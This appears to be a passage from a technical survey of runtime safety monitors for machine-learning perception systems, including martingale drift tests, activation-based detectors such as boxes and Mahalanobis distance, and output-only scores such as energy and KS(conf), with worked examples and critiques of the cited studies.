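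With λ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.64 multiplies the wealth by 0.625, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and p-values of 0.04 and 0.01 multiply it by 2.5 and 5. Suppose the p-values are 0.64, 0.25, 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The wealth starts at 1, falls to 0.63, stays there, then rises to 3.1, 7.8, 39 and 195. According to Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and makes fair bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If nothing had changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 would be at most 1 percent, so a wealth of 195 is strong evidence of a change.

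Cai and Koutsoukos apply this to each image separately. Their VAE draws *N* codes for an image and rebuilds it *N* times, which gives *N* slightly different errors and *N* p-values. They average over all values of λ, so nobody has to choose one:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \lambda p_k^{\lambda-1}\,d\lambda$$

A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) then adds up the evidence from one image to the next. Because *M* can become enormous, the detector uses its logarithm. It subtracts a constant δ at each step and never lets the total fall below zero:

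$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The table shows an invented run with δ = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, settings that Cai and Koutsoukos used with *N* = 10. The total includes images up to the previous one.

| Image | Scene | log *M* | Total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary road | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Unfamiliar traffic sign | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | Ordinary road | 2 | 34 |
| 4 | Ordinary road | 2 | 30 |
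| 5 | Heavy rain | 40 | 26 |
| 6 | Heavy rain | 40 | 60 |
| 7 | Heavy rain | 40 | 94 |
| 8 | Heavy rain | 40 | 128 |
| 9 | Heavy rain | 40 | 162 (alarm) |

The sign alone does not trigger an alarm, and the total begins to fall once the car has passed it. Persistent rain does.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector on a simulated emergency brake, in which a network estimates the distance to a stationary car ahead. The training images contained only light rain. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain became heavier than that. In one of these, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. With the settings above, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 runs and in none of the other 108. The average delay was 18.65 images, or 0.93 seconds, during which a car at 97 kilometres per hour travels about 25 metres. These figures may be optimistic, since Cai and Koutsoukos searched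 for thresholds that gave a short delay and do not mention using separate runs for that search.

The detector is also slower than the network it watches. Ten reconstructions took 37 milliseconds, while the network took 4 to estimate distance. Twenty reconstructions took 75 milliseconds, too long for a camera that delivers an image every 50. A second version of the detector takes about 2 milliseconds. It uses a network that maps all training images close to a single point, scores each new image by its distance from that point, and combines the p-values of the last few images.

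### How far the statistical guarantee reaches

Ville's inequality holds only if the bets are fair, and in practice they often aren't. Ten reconstructions of one image are not independent, because if the VAE reconstructs a traffic sign badly, all ten errors are large. In one of the braking runs, a speed-limit sign did raise the score. Successive video images are also very similar. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale running over a long video would keep growing even if nothing had changed, so their faster version uses only a short window.

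Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe another problem with any monitor that uses a fixed calibration set. If the set happens to contain slightly easier images than usual, ordinary images will get p-values that are slightly too small for as long as the monitor runs. A gambler can profit from this bias even if the inputs never change. CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, because its guarantees usually concern the average time until a false alarm, which may still be certain to occur eventually.

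The remedy that Liu and colleagues build on is to charge a tax on every bet, large enough to cover the possible error in the calibration set. With *n* calibration images, a standard bound on that error, which holds with probability 1 − *q*, is

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2n}}$$

For 2,040 images and *q* = 5 percent, *w* is 0.03, so the gambler profits only if the p-values differ from their expected average of 0.5 by more than 0.03. Earlier versions reacted slowly when a change came after a long normal period, because the gambler had been paying tax all that time. Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times. Their method detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs. The method still assumes that inputs are independent. That is more plausible for scans of different hospital patients than for 4,000 consecutive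 images from the braking system's camera, which cover only 200 seconds.

A change in the inputs may also be harmless. *WATCH* (2025) proposes martingales that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for harmful ones. They can also distinguish inputs far outside the earlier data from a change in the correct answers, which they can recognise only with labels.

### One score for every model

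Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on a network that steers a car directly from camera images. In 105 runs, black lines were painted on the road to mislead the network. The detectors correctly flagged unfamiliar inputs in all 105 runs, including the 36 in which the car didn't crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a monitor could predict from the images alone which attacks would succeed.

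An input monitor gives an image the same score whichever model processes it. In the SelfOracle experiments, two of the three steering networks had about 200 crashes or road departures each, and the third had 121. With ε at 5 percent, about a third of the VAE's alarms were justified for the first two networks, but only a fifth were for the third, because the monitor could not account for that network's fewer failures.

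The SelfOracle experiment also provides little evidence about errors on ordinary inputs. Stocco and Calzana trained the steering networks until they could drive several laps in normal conditions without an accident, so nearly all the events the monitor had to predict occurred in altered conditions. A network that occasionally steered wrongly on a bend on a clear day would have been a harder test, because the autoencoder would reconstruct that image well.

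New objects are also harder to detect than new weather. Koutsoukos reports a test with airport images in which aeroplanes and vehicles were familiar and people were not. A detector that combined a VAE with distances from a central point achieved an AUROC of about 0.85, which means that in about one in seven pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, it ranked the familiar one as more unusual.

### Learning where the model fails

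A designer can tailor an input monitor to a particular model without examining the model's internals. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, a 2024 study from York and Oxford, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues degrade labelled images in controlled ways, record how often the model is right at each level of degradation, and train a second network to recognise the levels at which the model performs poorly.

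They demonstrated this with a classifier for German speed-limit signs that was 98 percent accurate on 4,110 test images. To imitate haze, they mixed each pixel *x* with a haze colour *C*:

$$x' = (1-h)\,x + h\,C$$

With a haze level *h* of 0.4 and a haze brightness of 200, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 110 and a light one of 250 becomes 230, so the contrast between them falls from 200 to 120. Replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours imitated rain or grease on the lens. Five levels of haze and five of blur, each including zero, gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

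The classifier was at least 70 percent accurate on 15 of the 25 sets, between 40 and 70 percent on seven, and below 40 percent on three. Vardal and colleagues labelled each image with its set's accuracy band and trained the monitor to predict the band from the image alone. The monitor was right for 92 percent of the test images, compared with 60 percent for always choosing the most common band.

The method needs labelled images and the classifier's answers, but not its training data, weights or confidence scores. A buyer could therefore use it on a closed model if the supplier allows enough queries. After a model update, the buyer would have to run the queries again and retrain the monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a related approach that learns from sequences of observations to predict when a system is about to leave the conditions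 in which its model is safe to use.

The 92 percent figure comes from a favourable test. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. Both sets also contained the same artificial haze and blur, spread evenly over each image. The result doesn't show how the monitor would respond to real fog, or to snow covering half a sign. Vardal and colleagues plan to test more realistic degradations.

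The method is further limited because each label applies to a whole set of images, not to the classifier's answer on each image. A set with 70 percent accuracy is labeled safe even though the classifier gets 1,233 of its 4,110 images wrong. Designers can raise that threshold, though this causes more false alarms, but the undegraded images would still be labeled safe. These include about 80 that the classifier gets wrong, so the monitor is trained to accept those errors.

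## How do monitors use the model's internal activations?

Activations record how the network processed an image, which a monitor with access only to the input can't observe. A monitor that reads the activations can compare them with those from earlier images that the network got right.

A model's outputs often don't show that an input is unusual, even when its activations do. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the last hidden layer produces 512 activations, and the final layer turns them into one logit per class. With ten classes, 512 numbers become ten, so very different activations can lead to the same logits. For example, suppose a network computes its logit for "car" by subtracting one activation from another. The activations (3, 1) and (30, 28) both give a logit of 2. If no car in the training data produced an activation above 5, the second pair is clearly unusual, but the logit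 doesn't show it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar argument about confidence scores, which can be high for any abnormal input that lies far from the boundary between two classes.

Most activation monitors assume that, in layers close to the output, inputs of the same class produce similar values and inputs of different classes produce different ones. *Outside the Box* states this assumption explicitly, but the assumption does not cover classes the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on data without dogs, and it gave dogs and cats much the same activations, so a monitor cannot use those activations to tell the two apart.

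### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that reduces each activation in a late layer of ReLU units to a single bit, 1 if the neuron's output is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, the network processes the training images again, and the monitor records the pattern of each correctly classified image, separately for each class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those recorded for the predicted class.

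A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so many harmless images will produce a new one. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ) of a recorded one. If the only recorded pattern is 001, a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The designer increases the distance until a good share of the alarms on a labelled validation set coincide with errors.

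The paper gives the share of alarms that were genuine. For a network that misread 1.19 percent of handwritten digits, its figures also show how many errors the monitor caught:

| Accepted distance | Alarms per 10,000 images | Genuine alarms | Share of the 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

In a test on stop signs, 54.5 percent of the alarms were genuine at a distance of 3. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 240 images, which would mean that six of the eleven alarms were genuine.

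Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that a monitor that reports unseen activation patterns is easier to certify than a statistical one, because its reports are always true. A report means only that no recorded image produced a pattern close enough to the new one, so the model's answer may still be correct. With the allowed distance set to 0, 89 percent of the alarms in the digit test concerned correct answers.

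The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that is quick to search but impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the designer can use gradients to find the neurons with the most influence on a class and monitor only those. Finding them requires white-box access to the model, but the finished monitor reads only activations. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a newer implementation that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

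A single bit doesn't distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 100. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the value falls in. The tutorial points out that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the codes for the four intervals are 00, 01, 10 and 11, a move from the second interval to the third changes two bits, while a larger move from the first to the third changes only one.

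### Boxes

The box method in *Outside the Box* keeps the values themselves. To build the monitor, the designer:

1. runs the network on labelled inputs and collects the watched layer's activations for those it classifies correctly;
2. divides each class's activations into clusters of similar values;
3. records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster.

These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. At runtime, the monitor accepts an answer if the activations lie inside at least one box of the predicted class. Clustering is useful because a single box can enclose a lot of empty space. For example, if a neuron's values for one class were all near 0.1 or near 0.9, a single range would also include 0.5.

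The paper illustrates this with two neurons and two classes, here called A and B. Four inputs of class A produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The first neuron ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51, so the box for A is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. Five inputs of class B give the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose the network now answers "A" for three new inputs:

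| Activations | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.47) | Accept | Both values are in A's ranges |
| (0.45, 0.60) | Reject | The second value is above 0.51 |
| (0.02, 0.35) | Reject | The point is in B's box, but the answer was A |

The monitor would accept (0.45, 0.47) even if the input belonged to a third class that the network had never seen.

The monitor never rejects an input used to build it, because the limits of its box were set to include that input's activations, and the network computes the same activations and the same answer each time. The designer leaves out misclassified inputs, so the monitor may reject those, and it may also reject new inputs. *Outside the Box* shows that false alarms would disappear if the boxes had "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class could enlarge them, but a designer can't confirm this from a finite dataset.

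The networks in the experiments were trained on some of the classes in four image datasets and then shown all the classes. Traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, needed coarser clusters and boxes widened by 10 percent. On digits, with five known and five unknown classes, widening the boxes by 9 percent removed every false alarm but caused the monitor to miss some unfamiliar digits. The method took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 digits in four layers, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns in one layer.

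### Distances

Boxes depend entirely on extreme values, so one odd reference image can stretch a range. A statistical monitor instead uses the average and the spread. For a neuron with value *v*, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If a neuron's activation values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 99.7 percent of them are within three standard deviations of the mean, so the monitor can reject any input that produces a value outside that range. With many neurons, this causes too many false alarms. If 100 neurons varied independently, at least one would be out of range for 26 percent of normal inputs. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a monitor that allows a few neurons to be out of range. If it allowed two, it would reject fewer than 0.4 percent of normal inputs.

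Checking neurons one at a time also misses unusual combinations. Lee and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how activations vary together. Let *f*(*x*) be the vector of activations for input *x*. The designer computes the mean μ of each class *c* from its $N_c$ reference inputs, and one covariance matrix Σ from all *N* of them:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

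The alarm score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Each neuron's z-score is equally ordinary at (2, 2) and (2, −2), but the squared Mahalanobis distances of these points from the mean are 4.2 and 80.

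Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar ones. Using the distance in the last hidden layer, they detected 55 percent of the house numbers, compared with 32 percent using the confidence score. Combining several layers raised this to 91 percent. It rose to 96 percent when they also altered each image slightly to reduce its distance, which affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. This step needs gradients for every input, so a monitor with only grey-box access can't use it.

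The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce the same kind of probabilities as a softmax classifier, but other distributions can produce them too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the activations and found that no class was normally distributed.

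Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. They scale each activation vector to length 1 and store the scaled vectors of all the training images. The score for a new image, with scaled vector *z*\*, is its distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector:

$$r_k(x)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert_2, \qquad z^*=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

With *k* = 50, the value used for CIFAR10, a few odd training images can't make a strange input look familiar. At the threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour monitor missed 29 percent of unfamiliar ones on average over five datasets, and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38 percent. But the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, missing only 9 percent of house numbers, for example, against 28 percent for nearest neighbours. Its average was worse because of the other two datasets, both collections of scenes,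 where it missed 68 and 84 percent, against 19 and 48 percent for nearest neighbours.

The nearest-neighbour monitor also needs far more storage. For 50,000 images with 512 activations each, it stores 25.6 million numbers. The Mahalanobis distance needs about 267,000, and one box for each of ten classes needs 10,240.

### Recent variants

Scaling activation vectors to length 1 also improves monitors that use the Mahalanobis distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes Mahalanobis++, which applies the same formula to scaled activations and has no settings to tune. After scaling, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the monitor can no longer detect an input whose activation vector is unusual only in its length.

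*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. A familiar image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an unfamiliar one tends to be fairly far from all of them, so its distances vary less. For example, squared distances of 2, 40, 41 and 42 have a variance of 286, while squared distances of 25, 30, 31 and 32 have a variance of 7. The monitor combines this variance with the distance to the nearest class. It achieved the best results among the methods compared in the paper on CIFAR100 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

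Kim and Yoon also offer theoretical support for the assumption behind activation monitors. Late in training, networks tend towards "neural collapse", in which the activations of each class gather around their mean and the class means become equally far apart. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this arrangement needs at least 999 dimensions. A vision transformer with 768 activations therefore can't achieve it, and Kim and Yoon found that such a model separated familiar from unfamiliar images less clearly.

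Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the box method's yes-or-no decision with a score. One version counts the values that fall outside their ranges, and another adds up how far outside they are. In the two-neuron example, (0.45, 0.60) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.09 from the box for A, and (0.60, 0.60) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The monitor uses the score for the closest box of each class *k*. Since the predicted class may be wrong, the best-performing versions average these scores, weighted by the network's confidence $p_k$ in each class:

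$$S(x)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,\min_{b\,\in\,\text{boxes of }k} d(x,b)$$

The new monitor also reads convolutional layers, where each channel (a filter applied across the image) produces a map of activations. It summarises each map by its lowest value, highest value and share of positive values.

The table gives AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. "Far" datasets are very different from the training images, and "near" ones contain similar images from new classes. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for the distance to the training set as a whole.

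| Monitor | CIFAR10, far | CIFAR10, near | CIFAR100, far | CIFAR100, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Box distances, averaged over classes | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

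The boxes have a clear advantage on far datasets but a much smaller one on near datasets. The ranking also depends on the network. The ImageNet figures come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a vision transformer instead, the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on far datasets, slightly ahead of the boxes.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested which layers to monitor. On CIFAR100, monitoring convolutional layers as well as the last hidden layer raised the AUROC on far datasets from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered it on near ones from 0.80 to 0.77. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which help to recognise a very different image but not a new kind of animal in an ordinary photograph.

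### Checking for the features a prediction needs

The runway monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* checks whether the network has found enough evidence for its prediction, rather than whether its activations are unusual. The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes 384 activations for each. The researchers approximate these activations as a sum of at most eight of the 512 recurring features. For the whole image, they average the patches, giving more weight to those that matter most for locating the runway's corners, and note which features are present. With $a_j$ = 1 if feature *j* is present and 0 if not, the estimated probability that the prediction is usable is

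$$\hat p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b\le 0,\quad \beta_j\ge 0$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because *b* can't be positive, the monitor leans towards rejection when it finds no features. Each feature it finds can only raise the probability. Suppose *b* is −3 and three features have a weight of 2 each. The probability is 5 percent with none of them present, 27 percent with one, 73 percent with two and 95 percent with all three.

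An engineer can inspect what such a monitor relies on. When the researchers displayed the patches where selected features were strongest, they saw runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. They also estimated that 82 percent of the network's reliance was on features that appeared consistently across all four image sources. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80 percent even though its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4, so this percentage does not measure accuracy.

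### Learning from the network's failures

Unusual activations may be a poor guide to errors on ordinary images, because a detector can easily miss something common, such as a half-hidden person in a crowd. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this with the object detector YOLOv8. They fitted three monitors, one of them based on nearest neighbours, to the activations from images in which the detector had found everyone, and set the thresholds to allow a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in a set of 2,693 everyday photographs, and between 65.1 and 65.5 percent of the people in the photographs that these monitors accepted, so the monitors made almost no difference.

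One monitor learns from the labelled failures of a detector that finds people in images. It takes the detector's activations for an image and a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and converts each into a vector of 64 numbers. The monitor was trained to make the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector had found everyone and in different directions when it had missed someone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people.

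Most of this gain seems to come from combining the labels with both sources of information. A classifier trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description reached 69.1 percent, while one that used both sources without comparing directions reached 83.7 percent.

The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six image sets that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector without a monitor found 29.1 percent of people, compared with 32.8 percent with the nearest-neighbour monitor and 34.2 percent with the new one. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary and novel images, but the detailed results support that figure only for ordinary ones.

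### What these monitors need

All of these monitors must receive activations for every input, and the designer needs reference data to build them. The other requirements differ:

| Monitor | Labels for the reference data | Needed on every input |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, boxes | Correct classes | Watched layers and the predicted class |
| Box distances, averaged over classes | Correct classes | Several layers and all confidence scores |
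| Mahalanobis | Correct classes | Watched layers, plus gradients if the monitor alters the image |
| Nearest neighbours | None | The last hidden layer |
| Interpretable runway features | Whether the runway is in view | Activations of every patch and their weights in the prediction |
| Learned failures | Whether the detector missed anyone | Activations at three scales, plus the image for DINO |

The reference data must be representative, because a box monitor built without night-time images will probably reject many correct answers at night. A buyer can build the boxes from its own labelled images instead of the original training set. The monitor is then guaranteed not to reject the buyer's images that the model classifies correctly, but this guarantee no longer covers the supplier's images.

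One experiment in *Outside the Box* suggests that adding such data can help. When the boxes also included test images of the known classes, detection of unknown classes hardly changed in many cases. The false alarms disappeared, but this was guaranteed because the evaluation used the same images.

A designer can easily extend many of these monitors while the network stays the same, by widening a range or storing another vector. After the network is retrained, the designer has to run the reference data through the new version and rebuild the monitor. This took less than three minutes on a laptop for the boxes built from 60,000 digits. A monitor that learns from failures takes more work to rebuild, because someone must first compare the new network's answers with the correct ones to find where it fails.

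## What can a monitor tell from outputs alone?

A buyer who can't read a model's activations still receives its outputs, but some interfaces return more output than others. Each interface in the table also permits the checks in the rows below it.

| What the interface returns | Checks that this adds |
|---|---|
| Logits | Energy score |
| A probability for every class | Temperature scaling |
| The highest probability | Thresholds on confidence, and KS(conf) for batches of images |
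| The answer only | Rules about plausible answers, tests with altered inputs, comparison with another sensor |

### Logits and the energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all of a classifier's logits into one number, called the energy. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class *i*, the energy of input *x* is

$$E(x) = -T\,\ln\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

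When the temperature *T* is 1, the largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to the negative of the largest logit. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energies. The monitor rejects an image if its energy is above a threshold that the designer sets using familiar images.

The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose two inputs produce the logits (10, 0) and (2, −8). The gap is 10 in both cases, so both inputs give the first class a probability of 99.995 percent, but their energies are about −10 and −2. Adding any constant *c* to every logit lowers the energy by *c* and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a monitor cannot calculate the energy from the probabilities alone, however precisely the interface reports them.

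The logarithm of the highest probability is the sum of the largest logit and the energy:

$$\ln p_{\max}(x) = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

On familiar images the largest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower, so the two partly cancel in the confidence score. One network in the paper had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

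In the main test, the network was trained on CIFAR10, and the unfamiliar images came from six other datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, a monitor using the highest probability missed 51 percent of unfamiliar ones on average, while one using the energy missed 33 percent. But using the energy raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it for textures and house numbers. The energy's advantage therefore depends on where the designer sets the threshold. Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, which reduced the misses to 3 percent but requires white-box access.

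"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" explains its results by arguing that training lowers the energy of the training examples. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a constant to all of a network's logits changes the energy but not the loss, so a designer should test the energy on the particular model before relying on it.

### Probabilities and temperature

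The simplest monitor that uses a network's output probabilities rejects an answer if the highest probability is too low. Sun and Lampert tested this on five networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs of ten kinds of animal that were not among the training classes. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64, depending on the network. It was between 0.69 and 0.75 for video frames, which also differ from ImageNet's still photographs in other ways, such as motion blur.

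A different rule for using the same score would not have helped much. Sun and Lampert estimated the total variation distance between the confidence scores for familiar images and those for the new animals. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. It was below 0.2 for all five networks. For any test that uses a single confidence score, the share of unfamiliar images caught can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than this distance. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent could therefore catch at most 25 percent of the new animals.

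Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number *T* before applying the softmax. A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. For example, *T* = 10 turns the logits (10, 0) into (1, 0) and lowers the confidence from 99.995 to 73 percent. Designers use it to make confidence scores match the share of answers that are correct, which requires labelled data. With three or more classes, it can also change which of two inputs looks more suspicious:

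| Logits | Highest probability, *T* = 1 | Highest probability, *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 91% | 40% |
| (10, 8, 0) | 88% | 46% |

A buyer can apply temperature scaling without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant, which affects the energy score but cancels out here. But the buyer needs the probabilities of all the classes, and many interfaces return only the highest one.

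ODIN, a method from 2018, combines temperature scaling with a slight change to the image that raises the network's confidence. This tends to widen the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. Lists of output methods often include ODIN because its final score is a probability, but it needs gradients to find the right change. Lee and colleagues also needed them to alter images for the Mahalanobis distance. A buyer could in principle estimate the gradient by altering one value at a time and querying the model again, but this would take about 150,000 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

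When Sun and Lampert tried ODIN on their five networks, it raised the AUROC by at most 0.07. Even that gain was optimistic, because they chose ODIN's settings to give the best results on the unfamiliar images, which a designer would not have in advance.

### KS(conf): testing a batch of scores

Many confidence scores together can be strong evidence that conditions have changed, even though a single score is weak evidence. KS(conf) therefore compares a batch of scores with scores it recorded earlier, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution.

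To calibrate the test at installation, the system records the confidence scores of *n* images and sorts them into increasing order, $Z_1$ to $Z_n$. It then builds a function *F* that gives the approximate share of calibration scores below any value *p*. For *p* between $Z_k$ and $Z_{k+1}$,

$$F(p) = \frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{p - Z_k}{(n+1)(Z_{k+1} - Z_k)}$$

with $Z_0 = 0$ and $Z_{n+1} = 1$. If the calibration scores are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98, *F* turns them into 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A new score of 0.85 lies halfway between the second and third, so it becomes 0.5. As long as conditions stay the same, the transformed scores are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, even for a network that is almost always overconfident.

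In operation, the system transforms the scores of a batch of *m* images, sorts them and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

$$KS = \max_{k=1,\dots,m}\;\max\left(Z'_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\;\; \frac{k}{m} - Z'_k\right)$$

For example, suppose a batch of three has the transformed scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. All three are at or below 0.4, where an even spread would put only 40 percent of them, so *KS* is 0.6. The system raises an alarm if *KS* exceeds a threshold that depends on the accepted false-alarm rate α and the batch size:

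$$\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{-0.5\,\ln(\alpha/2)}{m}}$$

For α = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.16 for batches of 100 and 0.05 for batches of 1,000. The formula is less accurate for tiny batches, so Sun and Lampert provide a table for them. The threshold for a batch of three is 0.83, so the example would not cause an alarm. For a batch of ten it is 0.49, so ten scores all below 0.4 would cause one. The threshold doesn't depend on the network or the original scores, so an operator can change the false-alarm rate while the system is running, without collecting new data.

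Sun and Lampert calibrated KS(conf) with 50,000 ImageNet images. With batches of 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected all ten kinds of animal and the video frames on every network. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when the average confidence is low, completely missed four of the animals: blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about the classes they had learned. KS(conf) also detected a frozen camera that sent the same image repeatedly. Batches of 30 were enough for this, because identical scores are very different from an even spread.

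They also simulated faults in the camera and looked for the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) detected the fault every time. The results varied greatly between the five networks:

| Fault | Batch size needed |
|---|---|
| Picture upside down | 100 to 300 |
| Red and blue swapped | 300 to 3,000 |
| Brightness halved | 500 to more than 10,000 |
| Left and right swapped | More than 10,000 for every network |

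Failing to notice that an image is mirrored is harmless if the task is to recognise a cat, but not if the answer depends on which side of the road something is on.

The main limit of KS(conf) is that it tests batches, so it can warn an operator that conditions have changed but can't be used to decide whether to accept the latest answer. An early version could also show the operator suspicious images. Sun and Lampert divided the range of transformed scores into equal intervals and selected images from the fullest one, because the scores should be spread evenly when conditions haven't changed. The selection always contained a larger share of new animals than a random one. Selecting the images with the lowest confidence instead was worse than random for blue whales and bobcats.

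Collecting a batch of 1,000 images also takes 100 seconds at ten images per second. The threshold assumes that the images are independent, but successive video frames resemble one another. If a batch is large enough, the test will detect differences too small to matter. An alarm shows only that the confidence scores have changed, not whether accuracy has fallen.

### When the model is confidently wrong

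NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Sun and Lampert gave it images of random black and white pixels, it labelled all of them "window screen", with higher average confidence than it had on real photographs. A monitor that rejects low-confidence answers would be more likely to accept these answers than correct ones.

Choosing another score does not solve the general problem. If a wrong answer has the same logits as a correct one, its energy, highest probability and score at any temperature are also the same. A batch test can still work if confident errors change the overall distribution of scores, but they don't always do so. KS(conf) needed 30 images to detect the fault on NASNetAlarge when 60 percent of the pixels were replaced by black or white ones, but 1,000 when 80 percent were replaced, because the network's confidence had returned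 almost to its usual distribution.

To catch such an error on a single image, a monitor needs other evidence, such as a rule about what the answer can be, the model's answer to a related input, or a measurement from a different sensor. None of these requires a confidence score.

### Rules about plausible answers

An engineer often knows that certain answers can't be right, or are at least very unlikely. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* turns such knowledge into small programs that check a model's outputs. An assertion can return a simple yes or no, or a number that indicates how serious the problem is. The paper's examples include:

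- A car should not disappear from a video for a moment and then return.
- Three vehicles should not overlap almost completely, since at least one would hide the others.
- A person's identity should not change within one scene of a television news programme.
- The atoms of two proteins that a model predicts will bind should not occupy the same space.

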